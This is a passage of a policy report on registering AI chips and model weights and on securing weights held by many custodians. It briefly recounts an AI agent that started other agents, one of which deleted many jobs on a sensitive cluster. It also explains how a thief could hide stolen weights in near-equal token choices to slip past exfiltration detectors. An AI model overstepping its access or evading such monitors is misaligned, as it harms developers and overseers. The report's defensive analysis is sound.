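In March 2025 the Commission concluded that requiring small ships to report their emissions was not yet worthwhile, because the administrative costs would significantly outweigh the benefits. Vessels outside the reporting rules are 43% of all vessels but produce only 9% of the emissions (MNI's *EMISSIONS* (2025) summarises the analysis). Small chip owners similarly account for much of the paperwork and little of the computing capacity. But emissions from small ships do the same harm per tonne as those from large ones and nobody gains by collecting them, whereas somebody might gain a great deal by collecting small lots of chips.

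### Making sellers and cloud companies do the checking

An agency with too few inspectors can make others do part of the work. Chip sellers are a good choice because there are few of them and they already deal with buyers. The American rule of November 2026 already relies on exporters to find out whom a foreign data centre serves. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that exporters also use commercial screening services to search company filings for links to restricted firms, and compare a customer's stated use for the chips with public information about its business. That comparison should rule out, for example, a company that registered last month as a furniture importer and wants 200 AI chips.

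Cloud companies could do the same for customers who rent, whom no list of chip owners would show.

Kessler says that BIS imposed $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million the year before, and that a case against the equipment maker Applied Materials ended in a $252 million settlement. Fines of this size give a large company with a reputation and assets good reason to be careful, but a reseller with six employees can close and reopen under another name, and much of the smuggling has gone through intermediaries of that kind.

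The main objection to screening by sellers is that they earn money from every sale they approve. A seller that turns away a doubtful customer loses the order to a competitor who asks fewer questions, unless the penalties are high enough and the agency checks a sample of approved sales. Screening also ends when the chips leave the warehouse, so it would not reveal a resale two years later. Avellar and Grunewald accept that it cannot serve as continuing supervision.

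Company filings are an uneven source of ownership information. FinCEN counted at least 30 countries with some form of central ownership register in 2022, though more than 100 had promised reforms. The American database was confidential, so chip sellers could not search it even before the Treasury narrowed its coverage.

Screening would also cost small buyers more per chip. If a seller spends $2,000 checking each new customer, that comes to $125 a chip on an order of 16 and 20 cents a chip on an order of 10,000. Some sellers would stop taking small orders from unfamiliar buyers. Holland & Knight already describes the November rule as a significant new compliance burden for companies throughout the chip trade, including data-centre operators.

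### Accredited private auditors

A government could instead license private firms to make the visits and require holders or exporters to hire them. No accreditation system for chip auditors exists. Avellar and Grunewald think one run by BIS could expand enforcement without a matching increase in government staff.

In Europe's carbon market, accredited verifiers check industrial sites' emissions reports, and government officials then check the verified reports. In 2024 national bodies had accredited 94 verifiers for industrial sites, or one for about every 93 sites. Officials rejected 37 verified reports that year, less than half of one per cent, and fined 31 sites for emitting more than their allowances covered.

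The supervision of the verifiers is harder to judge. Four countries recorded 45 complaints about them, and five reported 50 breaches of the verification rules. Across the whole system, one verifier was temporarily suspended, two had to narrow the kinds of work they did, and none lost accreditation altogether. The verifiers may be good, but complaints and breaches came from only nine countries, which suggests that some authorities look harder than others. The checks on reports also vary. Poland said it analysed every report in detail, while Sweden said it analysed 5% of them.

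These figures describe the auditors' conduct and give little evidence of whether their visits uncover fraud. Chip inspectors would face people trying to deceive them, perhaps with dummy servers like those alleged in the Supermicro case. If the holder chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor also has a reason not to look too closely, because a firm known to be strict may lose clients.

The agency could remove part of that incentive by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. It could also repeat some of their visits. Rechecking 5% of 1,000 audits would take 50 visits and cost $1 million at the assumed price. An auditor that falsified ten of its 100 visits would have about a 40% chance of being caught in a year. For that risk to deter it, losing its licence would have to cost it much more than it earned from being lenient.

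Private auditing would shift the inspection work from government to private firms without reducing it. A thousand visits would still need people who can tell a working AI chip from a dummy, although a private firm may be able to hire them faster than a government can. The total cost could rise if the rules followed those of carbon markets, which require a verified report from every non-exempt site every year. If 5,000 chip holders each had to buy a $20,000 audit annually, they would pay $100 million in total, and an owner with 16 chips would spend 4% of their purchase price each year. Auditing a random 20% of holders each year would keep the cost at $20 million, as in the formula.

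### Moving small clusters into shared sites

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would go further and make small owners move their chips into shared, monitored buildings. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first, but could visit less often later if engineers can develop reliable monitoring on the chips themselves.

The 27,700 owners with 16 to 100 chips in the earlier estimate have about 970,000 chips between them, which could all be held at 97 sites with 10,000 chips each. Inspecting those sites monthly would take 1,164 visits a year, compared with 5,540 to inspect only a fifth of the owners where they are now. At $20,000 a visit, the annual cost would fall from $111 million to $23 million. Even if visits to the larger sites cost twice as much, the agency would save more than half.

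The owners would pay for much of this. The average owner's 35 H100s draw about 25 kilowatts before cooling. At an illustrative price of $200 a month per kilowatt, a shared site would charge that owner about $59,000 a year. The owner would save some electricity and floor space on its own premises but would also have to pay for the move. The agency would save only about $3,200 per owner. A government that wanted willing owners would probably have to subsidise them.

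Owners that keep their data in-house would also hand their hardware to a host that might work for their competitors. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would impose costs on industry.

Consolidation also makes it easier to pool chips. Chips scattered across 280 offices cannot readily work together, but the same chips in one building need only fast cables between them. The scheme is therefore safe only as long as the monitoring works. If a government expelled the inspectors, it would already have ten thousand chips in one place instead of having to collect them. A treaty could require hosts to keep different owners' machines on separate networks, and inspectors could check the cabling, but this protection would last only while inspectors had access.

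### Who should pay

All three arrangements could favour large companies. A cloud company that already has lawyers and a compliance department can handle a new form, and it might gain customers if small owners gave up their machines and rented instead. Start-ups and universities would have fewer suppliers to choose from. If the formula divided the full $180 million equally, each of the 33,000 small owners would pay about $5,500 a year, or $341 per chip for an owner with 16 chips.

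A charge per chip would be less lopsided. The same $180 million spread over all 20 million H100-equivalents in the world is about $9 each. The owner of 16 chips would pay $144 a year, and Google, with about 5 million, would pay $45 million. Google could fairly object that it was paying mostly to inspect others, though the whole industry benefits if small sellers stop supplying smugglers. The companies that pay most would also expect the most influence over the rules. A worldwide charge would also need an agreement between governments, and the IAEA's arrears suggest that some would not pay on time.

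Reimbursing small owners' costs would not remove every disadvantage they face. A visit takes up a third of a three-person start-up's staff for the day, while a large data centre has people whose job is to receive visitors. A shorter video tour, or posting one chip to the inspectors, would help a small owner more than a refund.

### Registers as a means of surveillance

Some owners will object to being listed. A chip register would show who has the hardware to run AI models without a large cloud company, and where that hardware is. That information would be useful to thieves and to a government that wanted to put pressure on a newspaper or university. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would create some new opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the risk is smaller than on the present course.

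American courts have so far allowed registers that require little information. In the company-ownership case, the appeals court rejected the argument that compulsory reports were an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment, calling the law "a uniform and limited reporting requirement". Requiring a company to declare how many chips it has, and at which address, looks similar. Warrantless inspections, or mandatory records of what each chip has computed, would be much more demanding, and the ruling supports them less. A register that requires less information is legally safer, but an agency that knows only chip counts and addresses cannot tell a forbidden training run from permitted work such as weather forecasting.

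Delegation eases the shortage of staff but makes the privacy problem worse. If sellers screen buyers, auditors visit them and hosts store their machines, three private companies have information that only a government inspector would otherwise have had. Each could lose it or use it for its own business. A law could forbid them to reuse the data, but the agency would then have to inspect the companies' records as well.

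A change in policy can also lead to a register being deleted. The U.S. Treasury has promised to delete the reports that American citizens and companies had already filed, according to its *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). The states that are suing want the court to stop the deletion, which they say breaks federal record-keeping rules and would deprive investigators of evidence. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026) says it is unclear whether the deletion has begun. Canada had the same argument over its gun records, and Quebec lost its attempt to keep them. A chip law could specify in advance how long the agency keeps an entry after the holder has sold its last chip, and what happens to the whole register if the law is repealed.

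## Registering models and the copies of their weights

Counting a holder's chips can reveal that it has secretly sold some, but counting cannot reveal secret sales of weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### Why copies cannot be balanced

Suppose a developer declares three copies of a model, one in its own data centre and two with cloud companies, and an employee then copies the file to a disk and takes it home. Inspectors who visit all three sites will find the three declared copies, just as they would if the employee had taken nothing.

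An agency can check a register of chips against the sales totals of the few manufacturers, but nobody has a total for copies of a model's weights. Comparing two incomplete lists doesn't help either, since a person who copied the weights in secret will be on neither list.

Even the legitimate copies are hard to count. To run a model, a machine has to load the weights into its chips' memory, which makes another copy. If a model fills the memory of 16 chips, a company that runs it on 100,000 chips has 6,250 working copies, as well as its backups. The number rises and falls with customer demand, so a register with an entry for each copy would be out of date within minutes.

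A register of organisations that are allowed to hold the weights is more practical. It would change only when a developer signed or ended a contract, and it would make some cases easier to prosecute. If investigators found the weights at an unlisted company, they could show a violation without proving how the file got there. However, the register would not help them find unauthorised copies.

### Developers, models and custodians

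A government could register the companies that train models, the models themselves or the custodians that hold copies. Each list supports different checks.

| Register of | What each entry covers | What an agency can check | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | A company that trains models | Who is responsible, and whether a large user of chips is missing from the list | Which models the company has trained |
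| Models | A trained model and its documents | Whether the declared model performs as described, and whether a public service uses a listed model | Whether the developer has other models |
| Custodians | An organisation allowed to hold a model's weights | Whether it has the file and protects it as required | Whether anyone else has a copy, or whether the custodian has made extra ones |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two tasks that are easily confused in a register: checking that owners use their computing power as they declared, and ruling out undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for all the work done in known data centres and making sure that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

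Tracking chips gives a register of developers or models some help with the second task. An agency with good chip records could notice a company that used thousands of chips for months but had declared no model. Baker and colleagues apply their scheme only to work on that scale, to avoid intruding on smaller users. A custodian needs far fewer chips, so such a scheme could easily miss an undeclared one.

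That leaves people as the main source of leads. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence among their methods, partly because these need little new technology. They are unsure how well whistleblower programmes would work, since that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. Such programmes are probably less likely to expose the copying of weights than a secret training project, because training needs a sizeable staff, any of whom might talk, while one person can copy a file.

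Scher and Thiergart think that monitoring every running copy of a model is critical to many policy goals but difficult, because an agency would first have to know about every copy. They think it more promising to keep the weights inside a closely monitored data centre, so that the agency watches the building instead of tracking copies of the weights.

### China's filing system

China has a large working register of AI services, under rules that took effect in August 2023. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to a notice from the national internet regulator (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026). Another 955 applications had completed a lighter procedure called registration.

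China's duty to file or register applies to services offered to the public that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies, explains that internal research and tools used only by a company's own staff are generally exempt. Because the duty depends on a service's influence on the public, a company generally need not file or register a model it keeps to itself, however capable the model is.

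In China, a company has to file if it trains a model, fine-tunes one or runs one on its own. It must carry out a safety assessment and file its algorithm, along with its own report on the algorithm's safety. According to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide to the procedure, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office then sends the application to the national regulator, which publishes a number for each service that passes.

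In China, a company that only calls a model somebody else has already filed registers with a local office. This normally avoids a full review of the model's original training process and data (Sabio 2026, *The Complete Guide to China’s AIGC Registration*). The company still needs its own safety and privacy measures. Hospitals, an appliance maker and Beijing's citizen hotline have used this route.

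Both lists have grown quickly. The table adds earlier official figures to the latest notice. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025). The total for the end of 2025 adds the 446 services that ECNS's *Students, SMEs fuel surge in AI usage* (2026) reports for that year. Sabio gives the June 2026 figures, and Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) gives those for August.

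| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not available |
| August 2024 | 188 | not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | not available |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The regulator added about 20 filed services a month in 2024, 37 in 2025 and 50 in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations grew faster, by 60% in the four months to October. The system can probably keep growing because the national office examines a model once and local offices handle the many small companies that build on it.

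Every launched application must display, prominently or on its product page, the name of the model it uses and that model's filing number, or its own launch number. This also makes the register easy to check against the market, because an official, a competitor or a customer can look for a missing number. But the published totals include no estimate of how many services operate without one. ECNS reports that 254,000 small and medium-sized AI software companies started up in the first quarter of 2025. Most of them probably offer nothing that needs a filing, but even a small share would outnumber the 2,200 entries on the two lists.

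By design, the system records only some of the holders of model weights. A company that downloads an open-weight model and offers it to the public from its own servers has to file, but a company that uses the same model only internally does not. Ten of the services filed between July and October 2026 run on mobile phones. Each has a single entry, even though it can put a copy of the model on every handset.

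### What the European Union registers

The European Union's AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models it considers to pose a systemic risk, and creates a separate database of high-risk uses. A developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can also add a model to the list on its own initiative. The notification identifies the developer and the model, but not which cloud companies hold copies.

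Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the EU AI Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal demands for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that more than 30 companies received these demands because they had neither published the required summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

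That episode concerns published summaries, not notifications, but it roughly shows how an agency can find companies that don't file. Companies advertise the models they sell, so officials could check the models on the market against the published summaries. They could not have done this for a model its developer kept private.

The database covers AI systems, meaning finished products such as a tool for screening job applications or judging whether someone can repay a loan. If two hundred companies each registered a product built on the same model, their entries would show who was responsible for each product but not where the model's weights were stored.

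The 2026 changes to the EU AI Act reduced what some companies must put in the database. A provider whose product falls into a listed high-risk area is exempt from the strict rules if it decides that the product poses no significant risk, though it must still register the product. The Commission tried to drop that duty, but lawmakers kept it, according to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*.

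The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the changes, calls such registration crucial for supervision and public accountability but shortens the form. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the product exempt or list the member countries where they offer it. They must keep their full assessment and give it to a national authority on request. An authority will therefore have less information to decide which assessments to request, and cannot tell from an entry whether the product is on sale in its country.

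The same regulation delayed the rules that define high-risk systems. They will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly, although providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. The database will therefore contain little information about older products for years, and registration under the act is too recent to show how many providers will comply.

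### American reporting duties and the rising count

The United States has no national register of models. It came closest under President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which told companies training models with more than 10^26 FLOP to report to the Commerce Department, including on who owned and possessed the weights and how the weights were protected. This was a step towards a list of custodians. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

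California has its own law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, which also has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This requirement covers unreleased models, which China's filing system does not. But the act does not require a list of the organisations that hold copies of a model's weights.

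In 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and the publisher Tim O'Reilly, proposed a national register of large AI models so that the government would know what the most powerful systems were and who had built them. A register is attractive because a government can ask for this information before deciding what rules, if any, the models need.

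A common objection is that the number of models above any fixed training threshold keeps rising. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning forecast 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028. They forecast 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP by then, expecting each year to add more of these than the last. In January 2025 American officials believed that no model had yet met the conditions of a control that started at 10^26 FLOP, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*.

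A relative threshold would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning estimate that 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. As with chips, this would keep the register short, but increasingly capable models would go unlisted.

The rising number of models is a stronger objection to the duties that might come with a register than to the register itself. Even 306 models would make a short list, a quarter as long as China's existing list of services, and one developer may account for several of them. Testing them all thoroughly would be far more work than listing them. More efficient training is a harder problem for a register, as it is for chip thresholds, because it lets capable models stay below the threshold.

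Anyone with a model's weights can train them further, so a register needs a rule for when the result becomes a new model. In China, a company that fine-tunes a model and offers it to the public has to file. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company as the provider of a new model if its changes used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. A register that followed the European rule could list thousands of lightly altered copies under one entry, while one that followed the Chinese rule would need a separate entry for each copy offered to the public.

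### Recognising a copy

A custodian register is more useful if an inspector can tell whether a file is the registered model. The simplest method uses a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the whole contents of a file. The developer gives the hash to the agency. A computer at the custodian's site then recalculates it from the stored file, and the agency can compare the two strings without seeing the weights. If they match, the file is almost certainly the registered model.

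A file whose hash doesn't match the registered one may still be a copy of the registered model. Changing one number in a trillion produces a completely different hash but has no noticeable effect on how the model behaves. Storing the weights with fewer digits, which companies routinely do to save memory, also changes the hash, as does further training, which alters nearly all the numbers. Hashes can therefore confirm that an honest custodian has the right file, but they are almost useless for recognising a copy that somebody has tried to disguise.

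A custodian could show inspectors a file that matches the register while running a different model. Scher and Thiergart suggest using trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved, to confirm that the model being tested is the one in use. Some Nvidia chips already have a version of this feature, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-funded government.

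A behavioural fingerprint identifies a model by its answers instead of its file. The developer can train the model to respond to certain secret prompts in unusual ways, or record answers that other models are unlikely to give. An investigator then sends the same prompts to a suspect service. This works without access to the weights, and it still works after a change of file format, provided the answers stay the same.

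Further training makes it harder to identify a model by its answers to secret prompts, because the model may forget some of those answers. Suppose there are 20 secret prompts, and an unrelated model gives the expected answer to each one 1% of the time, independently of its other answers. The table shows the chance that a model will match on at least three prompts, or at least five.

| Model under test | Expected answers per prompt | At least 3 matches | At least 5 matches |
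|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, lightly trained further | 50% | more than 99.9% | 99% |
| Copy, trained further | 25% | 91% | 59% |
| Copy, heavily trained further | 10% | 32% | 4% |
| Unrelated model | 1% | 0.1% | about 1 in 700,000 |

An agency that required three matches and tested all 1,245 services on China's filing list would expect about one false accusation. Requiring five matches would nearly eliminate false accusations, but most of the heavily altered copies would go undetected. Using more prompts would reduce both problems. But if the prompts leaked, a thief could train the model to answer them differently, and a service could refuse to answer any prompt that looked odd.

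An investigator with both the registered model and a suspected copy could compare their weights directly, since light further training usually changes most weights only slightly. To allow this, the agency would need its own copy of every registered model, which would make it the most attractive target for theft of any holder.

All these methods require a suspected copy to test. They can help show that a service offered to the public runs on somebody else's model, but investigators cannot send prompts to a copy that its holder uses privately.

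### The American export control on weights

The United States briefly had an export control on model weights. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models to its export rules, as part of the Biden administration's wider plan for AI chips. The control covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning. Sending the weights to any other country would require a licence unless an exception applied, and BIS would presume against granting licences for most destinations. The control also covered models trained abroad on certain American chips, so a foreign developer could have needed American permission to export its own model.

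Published weights were exempt, since a licence cannot restrict a file that anyone can download. Mondaq describes two exemptions that followed from this one. A closed model was exempt if it was trained with less computation than the largest open-weight model, so publishing a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have exempted every closed model trained with less. A company could also build a closed model on published weights without a licence, as long as its additional training stayed within 10^25 FLOP or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.

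The rule could have produced a partial list of foreign custodians. A developer that wanted to run a covered model in an overseas data centre would have had to apply for a licence or check that an exception applied, and BIS would have had some record of where the weights were going. The list would have left out copies that stayed in the United States and copies that a thief sent abroad.

No such record was created. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would withdraw the whole rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it in the meantime. In the announcement, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance Regarding* describes, BIS did not say what would replace the rule. The control stayed in the regulations until 19 November 2026, when a BIS rule removed it along with its extension to models trained abroad,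 as Holland & Knight explain. The control therefore provides no evidence about whether licensing can keep track of weights.

The new rule still affects models indirectly, through the chips that run them. According to Holland & Knight, a chip supplier may need a licence if it has reason to know that a foreign data centre serves a customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The customer itself may be from a country the rule does not list. The supplier has no official list of who has which model.

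## Keeping weights secure when many organisations hold them

A thief who copies the weights from one custodian has the whole model, while one who robs a chip holder gets only that holder's chips. The other custodians cannot then bring the model back under control. Police can sometimes return stolen chips, but nobody can prove that a thief has deleted every copy of a file.

### The weakest custodian

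Suppose each holder has a 1% chance of suffering a theft each year, and the thefts are independent. If a thief takes everything the victim has, the expected loss of chips is 1% of the stock a year, whether five equal holders share it or a hundred. For weights, the relevant risk is that at least one custodian's copy is stolen, and with n custodians the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^n.

| Custodians | Chance of at least one theft in a year | In five years |
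|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22% |
| 20 | 18% | 63% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

A hundred custodians could match the combined yearly risk of five only if each cut its chance of theft to about 0.05%, a twentieth of the figure in the example. Good security at most of them would not be enough. If 99 custodians each have a 0.1% chance, their combined risk is 9.4%, and adding a careless one with a 10% chance raises it to 18.5%. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, similarly warned in its study of weight security that a thief can still succeed if a less secure copy exists elsewhere.

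The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody knows how often thieves copy weights. RAND counted one known case, and arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both developers had already shared the weights with outsiders: approved researchers in Meta's case and early customers in Mistral's.

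Security failures at different custodians are probably not independent, because custodians tend to run the same operating systems, cloud tools and security libraries. One flaw in shared software can expose many sites at once. RAND's examples include WannaCry, malicious software that infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, and OpenSSL, widely used software for encrypting internet traffic, in which 21 high-severity flaws were reported in nine years.

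If half of each custodian's 1% risk came from a flaw that hit all of them together, the yearly chance of losing the model would be about 3% with five custodians and 40% with a hundred. Both figures are lower than if the risks were independent, because a thief gains nothing by copying the same file from several places. But this calculation assumes that each custodian's risk stays at 1%, and it would probably rise. Attackers will spend more on finding a flaw in software that more sites run, and that flaw could expose every model those sites hold.

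Attackers can also exploit a known flaw until every custodian has installed the fix, so among a hundred custodians they need only one that is behind with its updates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test from October 2026 in which GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, was able to use security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each.

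### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed about thirty experts on security and AI, then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each should stop. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it demands |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, a log of who uses the weights, sign-in with more than a password |
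| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, security reviews by outsiders |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying harder, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Hardware that limits outgoing data, chips that protect weights while in use, four independent layers |
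| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the highest security level, impossible. It did not think off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but disagreed sharply about the highest. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Detailed requirements for SL5 are recent, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, from May 2026, is a first version.

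Some security costs arise only once. For example, a developer can write software that lets staff use weights without copying them, then give it to every custodian. But each site needs its own guards, searches for hidden devices, special network hardware and people to watch for alerts. Staffing one guard post day and night takes about five people, so one post per site would take 25 people for five sites and 500 for a hundred. A university with two servers would need as many guards on its door as a company with ten thousand chips.

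The number of people who must be trusted also grows with the number of custodians. If each of a hundred custodians authorised ten people, a thousand would have access. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to roughly the low tens, though others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

### How far the leading companies have got

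*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's report, explains that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, designed its protections to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies. They do not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that neither it nor any other leading developer currently meets the standard needed to stop those attackers. This puts Anthropic near SL3, but with a gap in its protection against insiders.

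Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry have security roughly in line with SL4 once models can greatly help expert teams make new kinds of chemical or biological weapons, or can do the work of large research teams. The company will not commit to this on its own, arguing that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

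Isolation has also been slow to arrive. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of an isolated working environment, mainly to learn how much isolation would slow staff down, but had done less on the physical security this would require. It plans to run some models in isolated environments soon. It has also added the physical security of data centres to its goals, because it is building more of its own.

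One incident in the August document suggests how a theft might escape notice even at a company with a large security team. An employee whose AI use the company did not monitor gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, one of which deleted many jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone, but an agent or person copying a file would have caused no such damage.

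### Serving many users from a few custodians

The most common way to avoid having many custodians is for the developer to keep the weights and sell access over a network, so customers send requests and receive answers. OpenAI has described this as a way to keep its weights under control, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

When users reach a model over a network, a stolen password does less damage because the developer can cancel the password. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models. They could access one of them, Mythos Preview, for about two weeks. Anthropic shut them out within 90 minutes of learning about it, and they never had the weights. If they had copied the weights, shutting them out would not have stopped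 them from using the models.

Customers can still try to persuade a model to ignore its safeguards. They can also collect its answers and train their own model on them (distillation). Anthropic counts a distillation attempt as successful if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the copying model at coding, hacking or biology. It now shortens and paraphrases some of the text its model produces between steps, which made the copies less useful for coding and hacking. The results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls its defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get round them.

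People disagree about how much distillation has helped rival developers. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind wrote that its results seemed "impossible to explain through distillation alone" (The Decoder, *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*).

A developer can also let a few large cloud companies host its model, so that customers can use it inside a cloud they already trust. Because those companies own most of the world's AI chips, a handful of them could serve nearly everyone, and a register of custodians would be very short. But it wouldn't show how many buildings were involved. Five hosts with twenty data centres each have a hundred sites. The risk is probably somewhere between that of five custodians, which would be right if it came entirely from each company's central staff and systems,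 and that of a hundred, which would be right if it came from each building separately.

Anthropic expects theft of its model weights to become harder to prevent, partly because its computing is spread across providers with uneven security. It also says its own restrictions make theft more attractive, because stricter customer verification and better defences against distillation leave anyone who wants the model without its safeguards with fewer alternatives to stealing it.

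For customers that insist on keeping their data in-house, a developer could put the model on sealed hardware at their own site, using what engineers call confidential computing:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the site.
2. The chip there uses its secret key to prove that it is genuine and is running approved software.
3. The developer's server sends the decryption key to that chip alone.
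4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, and the customer sees only the answers.

RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND did not yet consider it ready for production use. RAND's Security Level 4 (SL4) includes it, along with guards and other measures that a customer's server room may lack.

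As with location checks, the owner can attack the hardware for as long as it likes, and a method that opened one sealed machine would probably open every machine of the same design. Even if most customers behaved well, a thousand machines might therefore be only about as secure as their shared design. The developer also gives up most of its monitoring. It could make each machine need renewed permission every few weeks to keep running, but that requires a network connection, which some of these customers want to avoid.

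### Limiting the data that leaves a site

A model's weights are far larger than the answers it gives, so a site that only serves the model has little reason to send out much data. A strict limit on outgoing traffic can therefore make stealing the weights too slow to be worthwhile.

Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. An ordinary data-centre line of 10 gigabits a second could transmit them in 21 minutes. Theft would take much longer if the site limited outgoing data to just enough for its normal answers. The table is based on answers of 500 words, or about three kilobytes each.

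| Normal traffic at the site | Time to send the weights if stolen data replaced every answer | Time if the thief hid 0.03 bits in each word fragment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers a second | 6 days | 20 years |
| 1 answer a second | 16 years | 20,000 years |

The limit on outgoing data is one of the few protections that work better at smaller sites, since a site with few users needs to send very little data. But a thief who used a shared flaw to get into a hundred small sites could take a different hundredth of the file from each, which would cut the time needed to copy the weights from 16 years to two months.

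Users would notice if a thief replaced every answer with stolen weights, so a patient thief would hide the weights in answers that look normal. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes that a trusted computer check the answers against the real model. It also recommends letting data leave the server only in reply to a request, so that a thief would need an outside accomplice to send the requests.

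The check works because a model picks each word fragment using random numbers, which a computer generates from a starting value called a seed. A checker that has the seed can predict nearly every choice. If the thief picks fragments without regard to the seed, the answers stop matching the predictions. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) describes a version that can run after every answer, indefinitely, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed level. In tests on four models, it quickly caught every thief who ignored the seed.

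A thief who knows the seed can do better by changing only those choices where two fragments were almost equally likely. Some of these attacks sent a few hundredths of a bit per fragment and went undetected for 250 answers. At 0.03 bits per fragment, the weights would take decades to get out, even from a busy site. But a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 13 answers, and a thief who already had the encrypted weights might need only the key.

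Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes limits on outgoing bandwidth and a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. By October 2026 Anthropic had also tested a prototype that checks whether answers come from a particular set of weights. While building it, the company began signing all its internal model traffic, which exposed one rare, harmless fault.

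RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about limits on outgoing data. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and a serious obstacle to legitimate work. A site that only uses a model to answer questions can work under a tight limit, but researchers move whole models between machines, and each exception made for them gives a thief an opportunity. At SL4, hardware enforces the limit, because an intruder who controls the software could switch a software limit off. A network limit can't stop somebody from carrying out a disk, and 1.56 terabytes fits on one small enough for a pocket.

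### Models that anyone can download

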